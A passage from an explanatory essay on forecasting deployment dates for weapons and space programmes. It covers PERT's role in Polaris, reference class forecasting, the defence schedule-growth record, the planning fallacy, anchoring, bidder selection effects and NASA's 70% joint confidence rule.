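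PERT's designers thought that asking for a separate probability of success deserved "serious consideration", and current simulations can include a branch for failure. But someone has to estimate the probability, because it can't be calculated from the network. Engineers have little to base that estimate on when nobody has yet made the technology work.

### Whether PERT made Polaris fast

PERT became famous through Polaris. Admiral William Raborn, who led the Special Projects Office, publicised it as "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age". Time's *The Company Doctors* (1959) credited PERT with helping to speed up Polaris and predicted that the missile would be in operation in late 1960, two years ahead of schedule. When the Navy launched the missile in 1960, the press gave PERT almost as much coverage as the launch. By 1964 there were nearly 1,000 books and articles about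 it.

*From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026), a student paper in a project management journal, still argues that PERT accelerated the Polaris programme. It reports that development took 20–25% less time than earlier expected and that the missile was delivered three years early. But Chao adds that PERT's contribution "should not be overestimated", and quotes the head of the Polaris planning staff calling it "cumbersome".

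For *The Polaris System Development*, Sapolsky (1972) asked the people who were supposed to be using the original PERT system about its use. Laufer and Russell (2014) quote his findings. None of the contractors' executives said they had used its data, and many thought the Navy's technical officers had. The technical officers denied it and said the programme evaluators had used the data. The evaluators named the Navy's representatives at the plants, who said it must have been someone else.

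Sapolsky concluded that PERT's value lay in what outsiders believed about it. With its computers and coloured charts, the office looked like a model of good management, which helped it win money and priority and kept comptrollers and auditors away. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a visitor assessing PERT for the Air Force recalls hearing that it wasn't much help to hands-on managers, who already knew their problems, but was exceptionally valuable for presenting the programme to Congress. The office's *SP PERT Handbook* (1965) gives a similar reason for its existence: the Secretary of Defense's staff were paying very close attention to the techniques used to manage new weapons.

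The timing also casts doubt on the Navy's claim. The Navy set up the office in late 1955, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Work on PERT began only in January 1958, and that July the team was still collecting data on the missile and three of its components. PERT can't have affected the first two years, and it covered only part of the system for some time afterwards. Whether Polaris was "ahead of schedule" also depends on which schedule is used, because the Navy brought the date forward during the programme. The 20–25% figure compares Polaris with expectations, so it doesn't separate PERT's effect from other things that might have made the programme fast. According to the *DARJ Reading List Jan 2011* (2011), a US defence acquisition journal's guide to books, Sapolsky's own explanations included a widely accepted strategic need, competent managers and a design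 that didn't require a fundamental advance in technology.

Sapolsky's interviews leave open the possibility that PERT was useful. Drawing the network may have helped contractors see who was waiting for whom, even if nobody read the printouts. Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, accepts that PERT never played the part usually claimed for it, but says that planning techniques serve to coordinate work, build trust and make the future seem predictable. PERT may also have saved time indirectly, if it spared the programme a funding fight or an audit. That benefit would come from appearing to have good estimates, so a programme could get it even if its estimates were bad.

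A detailed network is therefore weak evidence that anyone used it to set the date, although the arithmetic still works as well for a radar as for a missile. A better test is to ask what finish dates the network gave over the past year and which decisions managers changed because of them.

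## Checking the date against past programmes

A network of tasks includes only the work that somebody thought of. A planner can instead look at how long similar projects took. Those durations include the time spent on work that earlier planners forgot, and the delays from failed tests and lost funding. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this approach the *outside view*, in contrast to the *inside view* that planners get from the details of their own project. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed it into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*, at first mainly to forecast the costs of roads and railways.

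### From past projects to a date

Suppose the navy uses this procedure to check its radar's date. It first chooses the class of past programmes, which has to be large enough to show how much outcomes vary and similar enough to its own for that variation to be relevant. The navy finds ten finished radars that started at the same milestone. It should settle on these ten before looking at how late they were, because afterwards it could easily find a reason to leave out the worst.

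The planner then lists the outcomes in order. Suppose the ten radars had schedule growth of −5, 0, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120%. Half had growth of 20% or less, and eight had growth of 50% or less. The average is 35%, which is above the middle of the list because a programme can finish only a little early but can run very late.

The next step is to place the new project in the list. The radar's baseline allows six years from 2026. Growth of 20% would make that 7.2 years, so the radar has about an even chance of being ready by early 2033. Growth of 50% would make it nine years, so the radar has an 80% chance of being ready by 2035. To meet the promised date of 2032, it would have to finish on schedule or early, as only two of the ten past programmes did.

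These percentages apply to the six-year baseline, because growth was measured from the baseline. The engineers' even-odds estimate was eight years, and adding 20% to it would allow for the same delays twice. In this example, the engineers' dates, 2034 and 2036, are later than the dates based on past projects. That's no reason to overrule them, but someone should ask what the engineers know about this radar that would make it take longer to develop than its predecessors.

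Finally, the planner adjusts for anything that sets the project apart from the class. Each adjustment needs a written reason and, if possible, evidence that the same difference affected earlier projects. If the new radar depends on a semiconductor that isn't in production yet, the planner can look at past radars that had the same problem. Suppose there were four, and their schedules grew by 40, 50, 70 and 120%. The median is 60%, which gives a duration of 9.6 years and moves the even-odds date to the second half of 2035. Confidence in the team doesn't justify an adjustment, since most of the earlier teams were presumably confident too.

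Some reasons do justify an earlier date. Tate lists the kinds of system that the Pentagon can get quickly, including commercial products, upgrades that use proven technology, and combinations of existing equipment, such as the HIMARS rocket launcher, an existing launcher mounted on an army truck. The Pentagon can also get a new design quickly if it accepts ordinary performance in most respects to get one urgent improvement, as it did with the F-117A stealth aircraft.

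Software can justify a later date. Tate compared the cycle times of recent software-heavy programmes with a standard model's estimates of how long their code would take to write. The estimates were, in effect, minimums for the cycle times. Tate used only rough settings for the model, but a schedule shorter than the estimate for its software needs a very good explanation.

### What the defence record shows

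The programmes in Dwyer's record took an average of 6.9 years to reach IOC (median 6.6), and their schedules grew by an average of 31.3% (median 15.4%). Average growth is about twice the median because a few programmes were extremely late. In most categories, the slowest programme took more than twice as long as the median one.

A six-year plan would take about 6.9 years with median growth (6 × 1.154) and about 7.9 years with average growth (6 × 1.313). The median is the better choice for setting a date that the programme has an even chance of meeting. Someone budgeting for many programmes at once is better served by the average, because the budget must also cover the worst overruns.

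Both figures are probably too low. Dwyer left out cancelled programmes because their data became unreliable. When a programme's original estimate was missing, Dwyer used a later one made for production. Some programmes may also have rebaselined before the earliest report Dwyer could find, in which case the figures omit any delay before the rebaselining.

Other studies give slightly longer durations. Tate found a median of about eight years in roughly 100 programmes and parts of programmes, and *Buying for the Right Battle* (Etemadi, 2020) gives an average of about eight. Part of the difference may be because Dwyer's record includes upgrades that began at Milestone C.

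A planner also needs to know whether programmes from the 1970s are still a fair guide. Among programmes that had reached IOC, Dwyer found no trend by starting date in either cycle time or growth, and Tate found none in cycle time since the late 1980s. But Drezner and Smith (1990), in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, concluded that development had apparently slowed, although durations varied widely within each decade.

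These findings may be compatible. When Dwyer grouped programmes by period, those begun in the quarter-century after about 1981 were slower than those begun before or after it. The latest group included unfinished programmes, so part of its improvement may disappear. Drezner and Smith could have seen the rise in programme length, while a straight line fitted to both the rise and the later fall would show no trend. Old programmes seem usable, but it is worth checking whether the answer changes when the oldest ones are left out.

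Tate found that cycle times for the most expensive programmes had been rising even though the overall median was flat. The planner of a very expensive system should compare it with other very expensive systems, because the general average will probably be too short an estimate.

A rule that applies to many programmes, such as the five-year limit on the middle tier pathway, can also be checked against the record. Dwyer points out that the average major programme has never been that fast, and that unless requirements become much simpler, the pathway may be unsuitable for most types of equipment except vehicles.

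British programmes did much worse against their plans. *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (Gray, 2009) found that the average programme overran by 80%, or about five years, between initial approval and entry into service. With the same percentage overrun, a programme planned to take six years would take 10.8.

Gray blamed the delays more on money than on engineering. The armed forces competed for funds by asking for advanced equipment and underestimating its cost. The ministry almost never cancelled an order, so it had more projects than it could pay for and slowed them all to stay within each year's budget. The delays raised costs further because teams stayed on the projects longer and old equipment had to be kept running.

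The 80% figure is therefore a good guide for a programme in an overcommitted budget, but probably too pessimistic for one with secure funding. Britain's shortage of cancellations may also account for some of the gap between the two countries. Britain kept its worst programmes going, so their delays counted towards the average, whereas the United States cancelled many of its worst, which then dropped out of the record.

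### Whether optimistic plans cause delay

Tate suspected a deeper problem because schedule growth tended to exceed schedule optimism. Dwyer repeated the test on the larger record and also found a link between the two. Dwyer wrote that a programme can expect about 26% growth for every 10% of optimism.

The formulas' different denominators, which gave the invented radar 25% optimism and 33% growth, can make growth exceed optimism without any deeper problem. Call the class average *A* and the optimism *O*. The plan is then A × (1 − O). If the programme takes exactly the average time, its growth is

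(A − A(1 − O)) ÷ A(1 − O) = O ÷ (1 − O)

The gap widens quickly, and optimism of 50% gives growth of 100%. Nothing has gone wrong in such a programme except the plan.

The link between optimism and growth is also partly built into the formulas, because both include the planned duration. Suppose two radars each take eight years, the average for radars, but one office planned for eight years and the other for six. The office with the shorter plan scores higher on both optimism and growth, although its radar took no longer. A correlation between the two measures therefore can't show that optimistic planning made a programme take longer.

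Dwyer's equation also shows a much weaker link than the 26% suggests. It relates the logarithm of (1 + growth) to the logarithm of (1 + optimism), with a constant of 0.22 and a slope of 0.12. For a class that averages eight years, it gives:

| Plan (years) | Optimism | Growth if the programme takes 8 years | Growth from Dwyer's equation | Duration with that growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10.0 |
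| 7.2 | 10% | 11% | 26% | 9.1 |
| 6 | 25% | 33% | 28% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 31% | 5.2 |

The simple equation predicts 25% growth for a programme with no optimism. The first 10% of optimism adds only one to two percentage points, so most of the 26% growth predicted at that level is unrelated to optimism. Dwyer later added other factors to the model, found about 1% growth for every 10% of optimism, and concluded that those other factors mattered more. But the simple equation already had nearly the same slope. The apparent fall from 26% to 1% arises almost entirely because the first figure includes the 25% constant and the second leaves it out.

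In the equation, optimism also explains only about 3% of the variation in the logarithm of growth (adjusted R² = 0.03), so two programmes with equally optimistic plans can have very different outcomes.

The last column of the table is the most useful for setting a date. A programme that planned for four years would run late but still finish well before the eight-year average, so a short plan seems to be some evidence that a programme will finish sooner. A class as broad as "aircraft" includes both new fighters and modest upgrades, and a short plan may be realistic for an upgrade. This fits with Drezner and Smith, who found no strong association between the length of a plan and how well the programme kept to it.

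Dwyer takes the link between optimism and growth as a sign that major programmes may have a "speed limit". They may well have one, but this link is poor evidence for it because programmes with shorter plans tended to finish sooner.

To show that haste does harm, a study needs an outcome that isn't calculated from the plan. Tate describes one in which Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation rated space probes for complexity and worked out how long probes at each level usually took. Nearly all the missions that failed, wholly or partly, were ones NASA had tried to develop faster than usual for their complexity. Tate also cites Lawrence Putnam's model of software projects, in which each project has a natural duration, and a team that tries to go faster writes code before it has discovered all the work and has to redo much of it. These are better reasons to think that a very short plan can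 damage a project, though they come from space probes and software, and Bearden measured failure rather than delay.

A planner whose estimate is well below the class average should ask what makes the project easier than the others. If there is a good answer, the planner can keep the estimate and add the usual growth; otherwise, the class average is a better starting point. Dwyer's equation gives an overrun of about a quarter even for programmes whose estimates matched the average.

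### Central oversight and speed

Dwyer also used the record to examine whether close supervision slows programmes down. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central staff, has controlled major programmes tightly in some periods and left more to the Army, Navy and Air Force in others. Programmes that began in periods of looser control took 15.6 months longer on average to reach IOC. Their schedule growth was also 15.6 percentage points higher, though a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Dwyer recommends stronger central oversight to speed programmes up.

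The proposed explanation is that central reviewers stop the services from selling programmes with unrealistically early dates. If so, much of the difference in growth should disappear when the model accounts for how optimistic each plan was. The difference barely changed, and was still about 15%. The measure of optimism is crude, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation, but it doesn't support it either.

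The result also depends on how the researchers labelled each period. Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues (2020) had analysed similar data a few months earlier in *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform*, and counted the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, as loosely controlled and the 1970s as centrally controlled. Dwyer's later report reverses both labels, except for the years under Harold Brown at the end of the 1970s. With the earlier labels, the difference in cycle time was small enough to be chance (p = 0.17), while the difference in growth was clearer (p = 0.04).

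Either label is defensible for the 1960s, because McNamara took control of the services' budgets but his office reviewed each programme only twice. The finding is fragile because it is so sensitive to the choice of label. That choice may not explain the whole change between the two reports, which also used different statistical tests.

The record covers over 200 programmes but only seven periods of oversight, and much else changed between periods. From 1994 to 2007, when oversight was loose, the Pentagon also cut its acquisition workforce by nearly half and handed much of the management to contractors. Oversight tightened again in 2008, and limits on defence spending followed a few years later. The data can't separate the effect of oversight from the effects of staffing and budgets.

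Giacomazzi (2007), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Defense Acquisition Reforms and External Factors*, used contract data from 1980 to 2002 to measure schedule growth, or how far work had fallen behind plan. The reforms of 1986, when Congress created a central acquisition chief, had no detectable relationship with schedule growth. A revision of the acquisition rules in 2000 was associated with less growth, although it came in the middle of a period that Dwyer classes as loosely controlled.

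Oversight may also take time that Dwyer's figures leave out. In a GAO sample of 24 programmes that Dwyer cites, staff spent an average of two years completing the steps for a milestone review. Any preparation for Milestone B happens before the measured cycle time begins, so it isn't counted. The evidence is too weak to justify moving a programme's date earlier or later based on how closely the central staff supervises it.

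### Disputes over the class

Ten past radars are a small sample. If the new radar is of the same kind, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a one in eleven chance of being later than all ten. It has an 8 in 11 chance, or about 73%, of growing no more than the radar that is eighth in the ranking, which is a little lower than the 80% given earlier. With only the four radars that used immature technology, the chance of being later than all of them is one in five. Four cases therefore can't support a date with more than an 80% chance of being met, and a date with a 95% chance needs at least 19 cases.

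In a small class, one very late programme can also change the average a lot. Dwyer and colleagues found that 17 helicopters took 7.7 years on average, but they included the V-22, which took about 21 years. The other 16 average about 6.9 years. Someone planning an ordinary helicopter has good reason to exclude the V-22, because it was the first transport aircraft with rotors that tilt forward for level flight. Excluding it because it was so late would defeat the purpose of the comparison. Using the median instead of the average avoids most of the problem.

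The causes of delay are usually familiar even if the technology is new, though people who run a project often object that there has never been anything like it. *Why Schedules Slip* sorts 549 reasons for schedule problems on 22 large Air Force programmes from 1981 to 1994, about 25 for each programme, and aims to show that they were common to many programmes. Sorting makes this easier to show, since almost any problem looks common if its category is broad enough. But a forecast can still work when programmes go wrong in different ways, as long as their total delays fall within a similar range.

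For new technology, the planner can compare the project with others that were new in their time. Tate quotes a 2011 Army review that gives typical times from the materiel development decision to Milestone C: 6 to 11 years for a new system that uses proven technology, and 8 to 14 years for a revolutionary one, such as the first stealth aircraft. The hypothetical radar's plan allows eight years for this period. That is reasonable if its semiconductor counts as proven, but if it doesn't, eight years is the shortest time in the range for revolutionary systems.

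The choice of class is the most open to argument. A six-year plan becomes 6.9 years with the American median and 10.8 with the British average, and a programme office that wants an early date will prefer the American figure. Dwyer found no significant difference between the Army, Navy and Air Force, so there is little reason to restrict a class to one service. The type of equipment matters more. In one of Dwyer's models, satellites had about 35% more schedule growth than aircraft, perhaps because engineers can do little to upgrade a satellite after launch and have to get the design right beforehand. Programmes that start at Milestone C are also faster, so a new design shouldn't share a class with upgrades.

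Peter Love, who researches construction projects, and his colleagues argue that the cost overruns Flyvbjerg reports look large because he measures them from an early budget, set before the design is settled. Much of the later increase, in their view, pays for changes to the project, and overruns measured from the signing of the contract are far smaller. Flyvbjerg replies that governments decide to build based on the early budget, so its accuracy is what matters.

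The right comparison for a deployment date depends on the stage at which the date was set. If it was announced before the design existed, the planner needs to know how dates announced that early turned out. If it appears in a signed production contract, the planner needs to know how past projects went from that stage onward, because a comparison with the earlier dates would be too pessimistic. If two sets of past projects still seem equally reasonable, the planner should give the dates from both and list the projects in each, so that anyone who disagrees can say which projects they would add or remove.

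## Choosing the date to promise

By this point, a planner has an estimate built up from the tasks and a comparison with past programmes, and the programme has to give its funders one date. That date tends to be too early, as the average overruns of 31% in the United States and 80% in Britain suggest. The planners may believe the date, or they may know it is too early and promise it to win approval. It is also possible that most planners are about right, and that funders choose the proposal with the earliest date. Training planners to forecast better won't help if they already know the date is wrong.

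### Planners who believe the early date

In 1979 Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky described the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) looked for it among 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would finish, as well as dates for if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could.

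| Prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

On average the students took 64% longer than their best estimate. The true figure is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

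In PERT, only about one task in a hundred should take longer than its pessimistic estimate, but about half the students in the last row took longer than theirs. If engineers' pessimistic estimates are even partly as optimistic, the range of dates calculated from them will be much too narrow. A programme can check by comparing its old pessimistic estimates with how long the tasks took.

The students seem to have been too optimistic because they thought about little besides their plans. In a later experiment, Buehler and his colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of their thoughts concerned the future, nearly all of them plans, and only 7% concerned past projects. When the researchers had students connect their past experience with the prediction, a small-scale form of reference class forecasting, the optimism disappeared.

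The best evidence that these errors were honest comes from an experiment with 104 students. The researchers told some of them in advance that they would compare the predictions with the results. If students were only trying to look efficient, this warning should have made them more cautious, but those who received it were just as optimistic. On average, they were 74% sure of meeting their dates for academic work, and they met 37% of them. A comment on *Planning fallacy*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, offers possible evidence to the contrary. It quotes a summary of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimism. That account is third-hand, so it is much weaker evidence than an experiment whose details are known.

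A date that somebody has already asked for can also distort an honest estimate. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. People start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. In Aranda's *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (2005), 23 people, mostly computer science graduate students, estimated how long a software project would take. The documents they read differed only in one remark by a manager at the client, who admitted to having no experience of such estimates.

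| Manager's guess | People | Average estimate (months) |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | 9 | 6.8 |
| No number | 6 | 8.3 |
| About 20 months | 8 | 17.4 |

The 20-month remark roughly doubled the average estimate, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). But sponsors usually ask for dates that are too early, and the experiment shows very little about the effect of such requests. The 2-month remark lowered the average by only 1.5 months, which could easily be chance in groups this small. Aranda suggests that people may already be optimistic when nobody mentions a number, in which case an early date would lower their estimates less.

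Asking for a range didn't remove the effect. The 2-month group's maximum estimates averaged 8.7 months, while the 20-month group's minimum estimates averaged 12.8. Practice may not remove it either. Servatka and Zhang (2018) found strong anchoring in a laboratory study of task durations, and it persisted after people had repeatedly estimated and done the task. Telling people to ignore the number doesn't remove the effect, according to studies cited in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018). It is safer to collect estimates before the estimators hear what date anyone wants. The Navy's PERT office tried to do this by keeping the time scale off its charts.

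### Dates that win approval

Flyvbjerg argues that promoters of large projects often understate the cost and time on purpose, because the projects that look best on paper get approved. He calls this *strategic misrepresentation*. His main argument is that forecasts have been too optimistic for decades. He thinks honest error explains too little of this pattern, because planners should have learned from their mistakes and some forecasts should have been too pessimistic.

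The argument is weaker than it looks, because people can repeat an honest mistake for years. The students in the thesis study had little to gain from predicting an early finish, but they still mostly finished later than they predicted. Students also knew they were often late. In a classroom survey, they said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected.

Better evidence that some optimistic dates aren't honest errors comes from what programme staff say in private. In *Schedule or Event Driven?*, Husband (2014) recalls his work as a cost analyst for the Pentagon's central staff, when engineers, contracting specialists and managers in several programme offices told him that their schedules were too optimistic but that their leaders required them.

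In 2005, for example, the managers of the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter programme proposed about three years of development between Milestones B and C. Army leaders wanted the helicopter sooner, and the approved plan allowed 20 months, less than any helicopter in the analysts' database had taken. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in October 2008, after several missed dates and cost overruns of more than 40%. By then 39 months had passed since the baseline, longer than the roughly three years the managers had first proposed.

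Husband also repeats a programme manager's story about the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of missile-warning satellites. After a serious cost overrun, officials gave the Secretary of the Air Force three options. The Secretary chose one with a 3% chance of staying within its cost, after a senior industry official said the launch date was achievable. The programme missed its schedule again and had to rebaseline.

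The people approving a date may also want it to be early. According to Husband, before a 2009 reform law the Pentagon could start more programmes with the same money if each had an optimistic baseline, and some officials thought a demanding baseline would make a programme more efficient. Dwyer blames the services for "selling" their programmes, but the officials approving those programmes also had to be willing to accept them.

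Husband's examples don't show how common the practice is, because he chose them to illustrate failure and worked for the office that argues with the services about their estimates. Not all of them involve deception. The Army's leaders believed that troops needed the helicopter sooner, and they replaced the estimate with the need date. A rule against lying would not have stopped this, though the people they overruled may see little difference between it and deception.

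### The earliest bid wins

Promised dates can be too early even if every planner is honest and unbiased, because the buyer may choose the earliest estimate. Suppose the navy's radar would take any firm eight years. The firms can't know this, and each is equally likely to estimate six, eight or ten years, so their estimates are right on average. The navy receives three bids and picks the earliest.

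The chance that all three firms say eight or ten years is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 30%, so there is a 70% chance that at least one says six years and wins. The average winning bid is about six years and eight months. The navy will usually sign a contract for a radar that is going to be late, even though nobody has lied or made a systematic mistake. With ten bidders, the chance that the winning bid is six years rises to 98%.

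A buyer can correct for this by adding time to the winning bid. In this case, the correction averages 16 months with three bidders and nearly two years with ten. It should be smaller if some firms are faster than others, because an early bid then partly reflects a firm's speed. It should be larger if the firms know little about the work, because their estimates will vary more. The buyer can also choose the winner on price or quality and use all the bids to set the date.

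Selection also occurs when programmes compete for money within a government. Husband observes that the Pentagon's budget process favours the most urgent proposals, so the programmes it funds are likely to have the most hurried schedules. He adds that some were less urgent than advertised. In the early 2000s, for example, the Air Force's old tanker aircraft were supposedly about to "fall out of the sky", but they did not.

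### Telling the explanations apart

| What to look at | If planners believe the date | If they promise it to win approval | If the earliest bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates of the people doing the work | As early as the promise | Later than the promise | As early as the promise |
| Average of all the bids | Too early | Too early | About right |
| Lateness as the number of bidders rises | No change | May grow | Grows |
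| Dates when the programme rewards accuracy | Little change | Move later | Little change |

The bids are probably the easiest of these to check, because a buyer normally keeps the losing ones. If the winner took eight years and the bids averaged eight, selection is enough to explain the delay. If the bids averaged six, every firm was either too optimistic or promising an earlier date than it expected to meet. The private estimates would help show which, though people may be reluctant to write them down.

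The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) describes a case that looks like honest error. Managers of LADEE, a small Moon orbiter, had trouble listing the project's risks because team members overestimated the chance that their own parts would succeed. Outside experts identified more risks by drawing on earlier missions, and their estimate added eight months.

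The explanations can all apply to the same programme. An engineer may sincerely underestimate the schedule by a year, and a manager may then cut another year from the estimate. The buyer may choose the resulting proposal because its delivery date is the earliest of the five submitted.

### How much confidence to buy

The engineers gave the radar a 50% chance of being ready by 2034 and an 80% chance by 2036. If the uncertainty is the same on both sides of 2034, the radar has a 20% chance of being ready by the promised date of 2032. If the uncertainty also follows a bell curve, the radar has a 70% chance of being ready by early 2035.

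The choice depends on what it costs to be wrong. Suppose that each month the radar is later than promised costs the navy $8 million, because ships and crews are waiting. Each month that it is ready before the promised date costs $2 million, because the ships aren't prepared and the radar sits in storage. Moving the promise back by a month saves $8 million if the radar is late and costs $2 million if it isn't. With an 80% chance of being ready, the expected saving (0.2 × 8) equals the expected cost (0.8 × 2), and any further postponement loses money. In general:

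best confidence level = cost of a month late ÷ (cost of a month late + cost of a month early)

If a day late costs as much as a day early, the best date to promise is the one the programme has a 50% chance of meeting. If a day late costs 7 for every 3 that a day early costs, the best date is the one with a 70% chance. This calculation assumes that the promise doesn't change how fast people work.

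The programme office may lose the programme this year if it promises a later date, while the fleet suffers most of the consequences of a delay, perhaps under another programme manager. Promising 2032 can therefore make sense for the office even if it is a bad choice for the navy. Someone who would suffer from a delay should have a say in the confidence level.

### NASA's 70% rule

Since 2009, NASA has required its large projects to simulate cost and schedule together before they start building. They use the simulation to calculate a *joint cost and schedule confidence level*, the share of runs that finish both within the budget and by the date. NASA normally commits to Congress on a budget and date that 70% of the runs meet.

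A joint level of 70% means a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the date, which usually requires a higher chance of meeting each one. If cost overruns and delays were unrelated, a project would need about an 84% chance of meeting each, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. If they always occurred together, 70% for each would be enough. Many combinations of budget and date meet the rule, so a project can often keep an earlier date by asking for more money.

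By the auditors' 2015 review, ten projects with such an analysis had launched. Five had exceeded their development budgets, but only two by more than 10%, and average cost growth was under 2%. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 projects had gone over budget, with average cost growth of 53%. Five overruns in ten isn't strong evidence against the 70% figure, since ten projects that each had a 70% chance of staying within budget would produce at least five overruns about 15% of the time.

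The improvement is smaller than it appears. Three of the ten projects were measured from a new baseline. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, counts as 3% over budget, but it cost 83% more than its 2006 baseline. The auditors add that most of the ten were relatively small and simple. Managers of the Mars orbiter MAVEN, which came in 17% under budget, credited stable leadership and mature technology rather than the rule.

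These results also concern money rather than dates, and the largest projects have done badly on dates. In 2015 NASA committed to having the Orion crew capsule ready by April 2023, but its first crewed flight was in April 2026. The James Webb Space Telescope had a joint analysis when NASA replanned it in 2011, but it launched in December 2021 instead of October 2018. GAO's *NASA* (2026) puts the combined delay of the 18 projects now in development at 14 years, an average of about nine months each, though only two reported a new delay in the past year.

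The auditors examined nine projects closely and found serious weaknesses in the inputs of five. The carbon-monitoring satellite OCO-2 replaced one lost in 2009 when its Taurus XL rocket failed. NASA planned to launch the replacement on the same type of rocket, but the simulation left out the risk of another failure. Another Taurus XL then failed while carrying a different satellite, and OCO-2's committed launch date slipped by two years. OCO-2 launched seven months before the new date. For ICESat-2, which measures ice from orbit, the independent review board supplied figures on past overruns, but the project team chose not to rely on them.

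Several teams had used the simulation to justify the estimate they already had, adjusting the confidence level to match. Requiring a minimum confidence level encourages this, because a manager who may not promise a date with 30% confidence can assume smaller risks until the simulation gives the same date 70%. The software kept no record of such changes, so the review board couldn't see them. The auditors asked NASA to start recording them, but NASA declined and offered other improvements instead. Anyone shown a "70% date" should ask to see the earlier runs and how often such dates have been met.

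Compliance has also been uneven. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) testified that in some cases the agency had failed to establish the commitments at all.

### An earlier target inside the programme

NASA also gives its project managers a tighter internal agreement, funded at 50% confidence or more. Headquarters holds the difference between this agreement and the public commitment. Managers can spend the reserves in their own agreement but have to ask for more. NASA has to report to Congress if a major milestone is likely to slip six months or more past the public date, so a project can miss its internal target without a public failure.

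For the radar, this would mean working towards 2034 and promising early 2035. The invented navy did the reverse by promising 2032.

A programme also needs less margin if it holds it centrally. The signal processor's three tasks had standard deviations of 1.67, 2 and 1.33 months. If each team adds enough time to be 80% sure of finishing its own task, the margins add up to 4.2 months. A single margin of 2.5 months at the end of the chain gives 80% confidence for the whole chain, because one team's early finish often offsets another's delay. The saving disappears if the tasks always run late together.

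NASA pools money across projects for a similar reason, and the auditors questioned whether the 70% rule suits a programme with only one project, since there is no other project to share money with. Pooling helps less with dates, because a project that finishes three months early can't pass that time to another project the way it can pass on unspent money.

Setting an internal date earlier than the promised one fails if people stop taking the internal date seriously. Suppliers who learn that the real deadline is a year later may plan for that deadline instead. Missing the internal date should therefore have consequences, such as having to explain in writing why the programme should release some of its margin.

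### Promising a condition

A programme can also promise to deploy when the system meets a stated condition, rather than on a set date. A radar, for example, might enter service once it has run for 500 hours at sea without a serious failure. This approach suits technology that doesn't work yet, because any date would be close to a guess.

Husband distinguishes between *event-driven* and *schedule-driven* programmes. In an event-driven programme, planners work out the date from the time the tasks need. In a schedule-driven one, the date and the content are both fixed, and planners shorten the tasks until they fit. A programme with a fixed date isn't schedule-driven if it can deliver less at first and add the rest later.

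The Army's Rifleman Radio proved unreliable in development tests, and the programme had finished only 33% of the planned testing when its operational test was due. The Pentagon's testing office advised fixing the radio first. But the test was part of a large exercise with other systems and real units, which would have been hard to reschedule. The Army went ahead, and the radio proved unreliable again. A promise to start the test only after the radio had reached a certain reliability would have prevented this, but it would also have disrupted the exercise.

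The main objection to promising deployment once certain conditions are met, rather than by a date, is that shipyards and training units need dates, and a programme without one can go on spending for years. A compromise is to promise an interval after an event, for example that a radar will be ready 24 months after its modules pass their tests. If the modules pass in 2031, everyone can plan for 2033. The funders should also set a date by which they will reconsider the programme if the modules haven't passed. The condition needs to be as precise as a date, because a programme can quietly weaken a vague condition.

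### Whether a tight date makes people faster

The case for an early promise is that people work to the deadline they have. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available. *Parkinson's law* began as a joke about civil servants, but if it's true, a cautious date wastes time. Suppose the signal processor team promised its 80% date of 24.5 months and never finished before it. The average finish would move from 22 months to about 24.8, a delay of nearly three months.

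Buehler and colleagues provide some evidence that deadlines affect when people finish. Students with outside deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days, had 12.9 days available, and took 11.0. Their finishing times followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect). But teachers presumably give longer assignments later deadlines, and that alone would produce some correlation. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) treats leaving most of the work to the end as part of the fallacy.

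In an experiment published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch paid people to proofread three texts over three weeks. People with a deadline every week found the most errors, those who set their own deadlines found fewer, and those who could hand in everything at the end found the fewest. This supports dividing the work into pieces with their own deadlines, but it doesn't show that an earlier final date would have helped, because everyone had the same final date.

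These studies are about people working alone for days or weeks, mostly on tasks they know how to do. A deadline helps them mainly by stopping them from putting the work off. Weapons programmes have other causes of delay, such as failed prototypes or budget cuts by Congress, and a tighter deadline can do little about those. The planning fallacy probably carries over better, because large programmes also plan from scenarios, and Buehler and colleagues cite a study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take. Even so, planners can estimate a radar's overrun from past radars but not from the students' 64%.

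Tight dates also cause problems that proofreading doesn't reveal. Husband accepts that an ambitious date can bring out people's best work, but warns that an impossible one leads them to take shortcuts or stop trying. Aranda points out that a low estimate may produce a smaller or worse product, in which case less time has been saved than it appears. Bearden's findings on rushed space probes suggest the same danger.

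A manager who wants the benefit of a deadline can set one for work that a team controls and can finish within a few months, such as a software release or a test report. The manager can then keep the date promised to the fleet in line with the evidence.

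## Meeting a date that cannot move

When the work will take longer than the time available and the people in charge won't move the date, something else has to change. They may refuse because they are fighting a war, or because a president has announced the deadline to the whole country.

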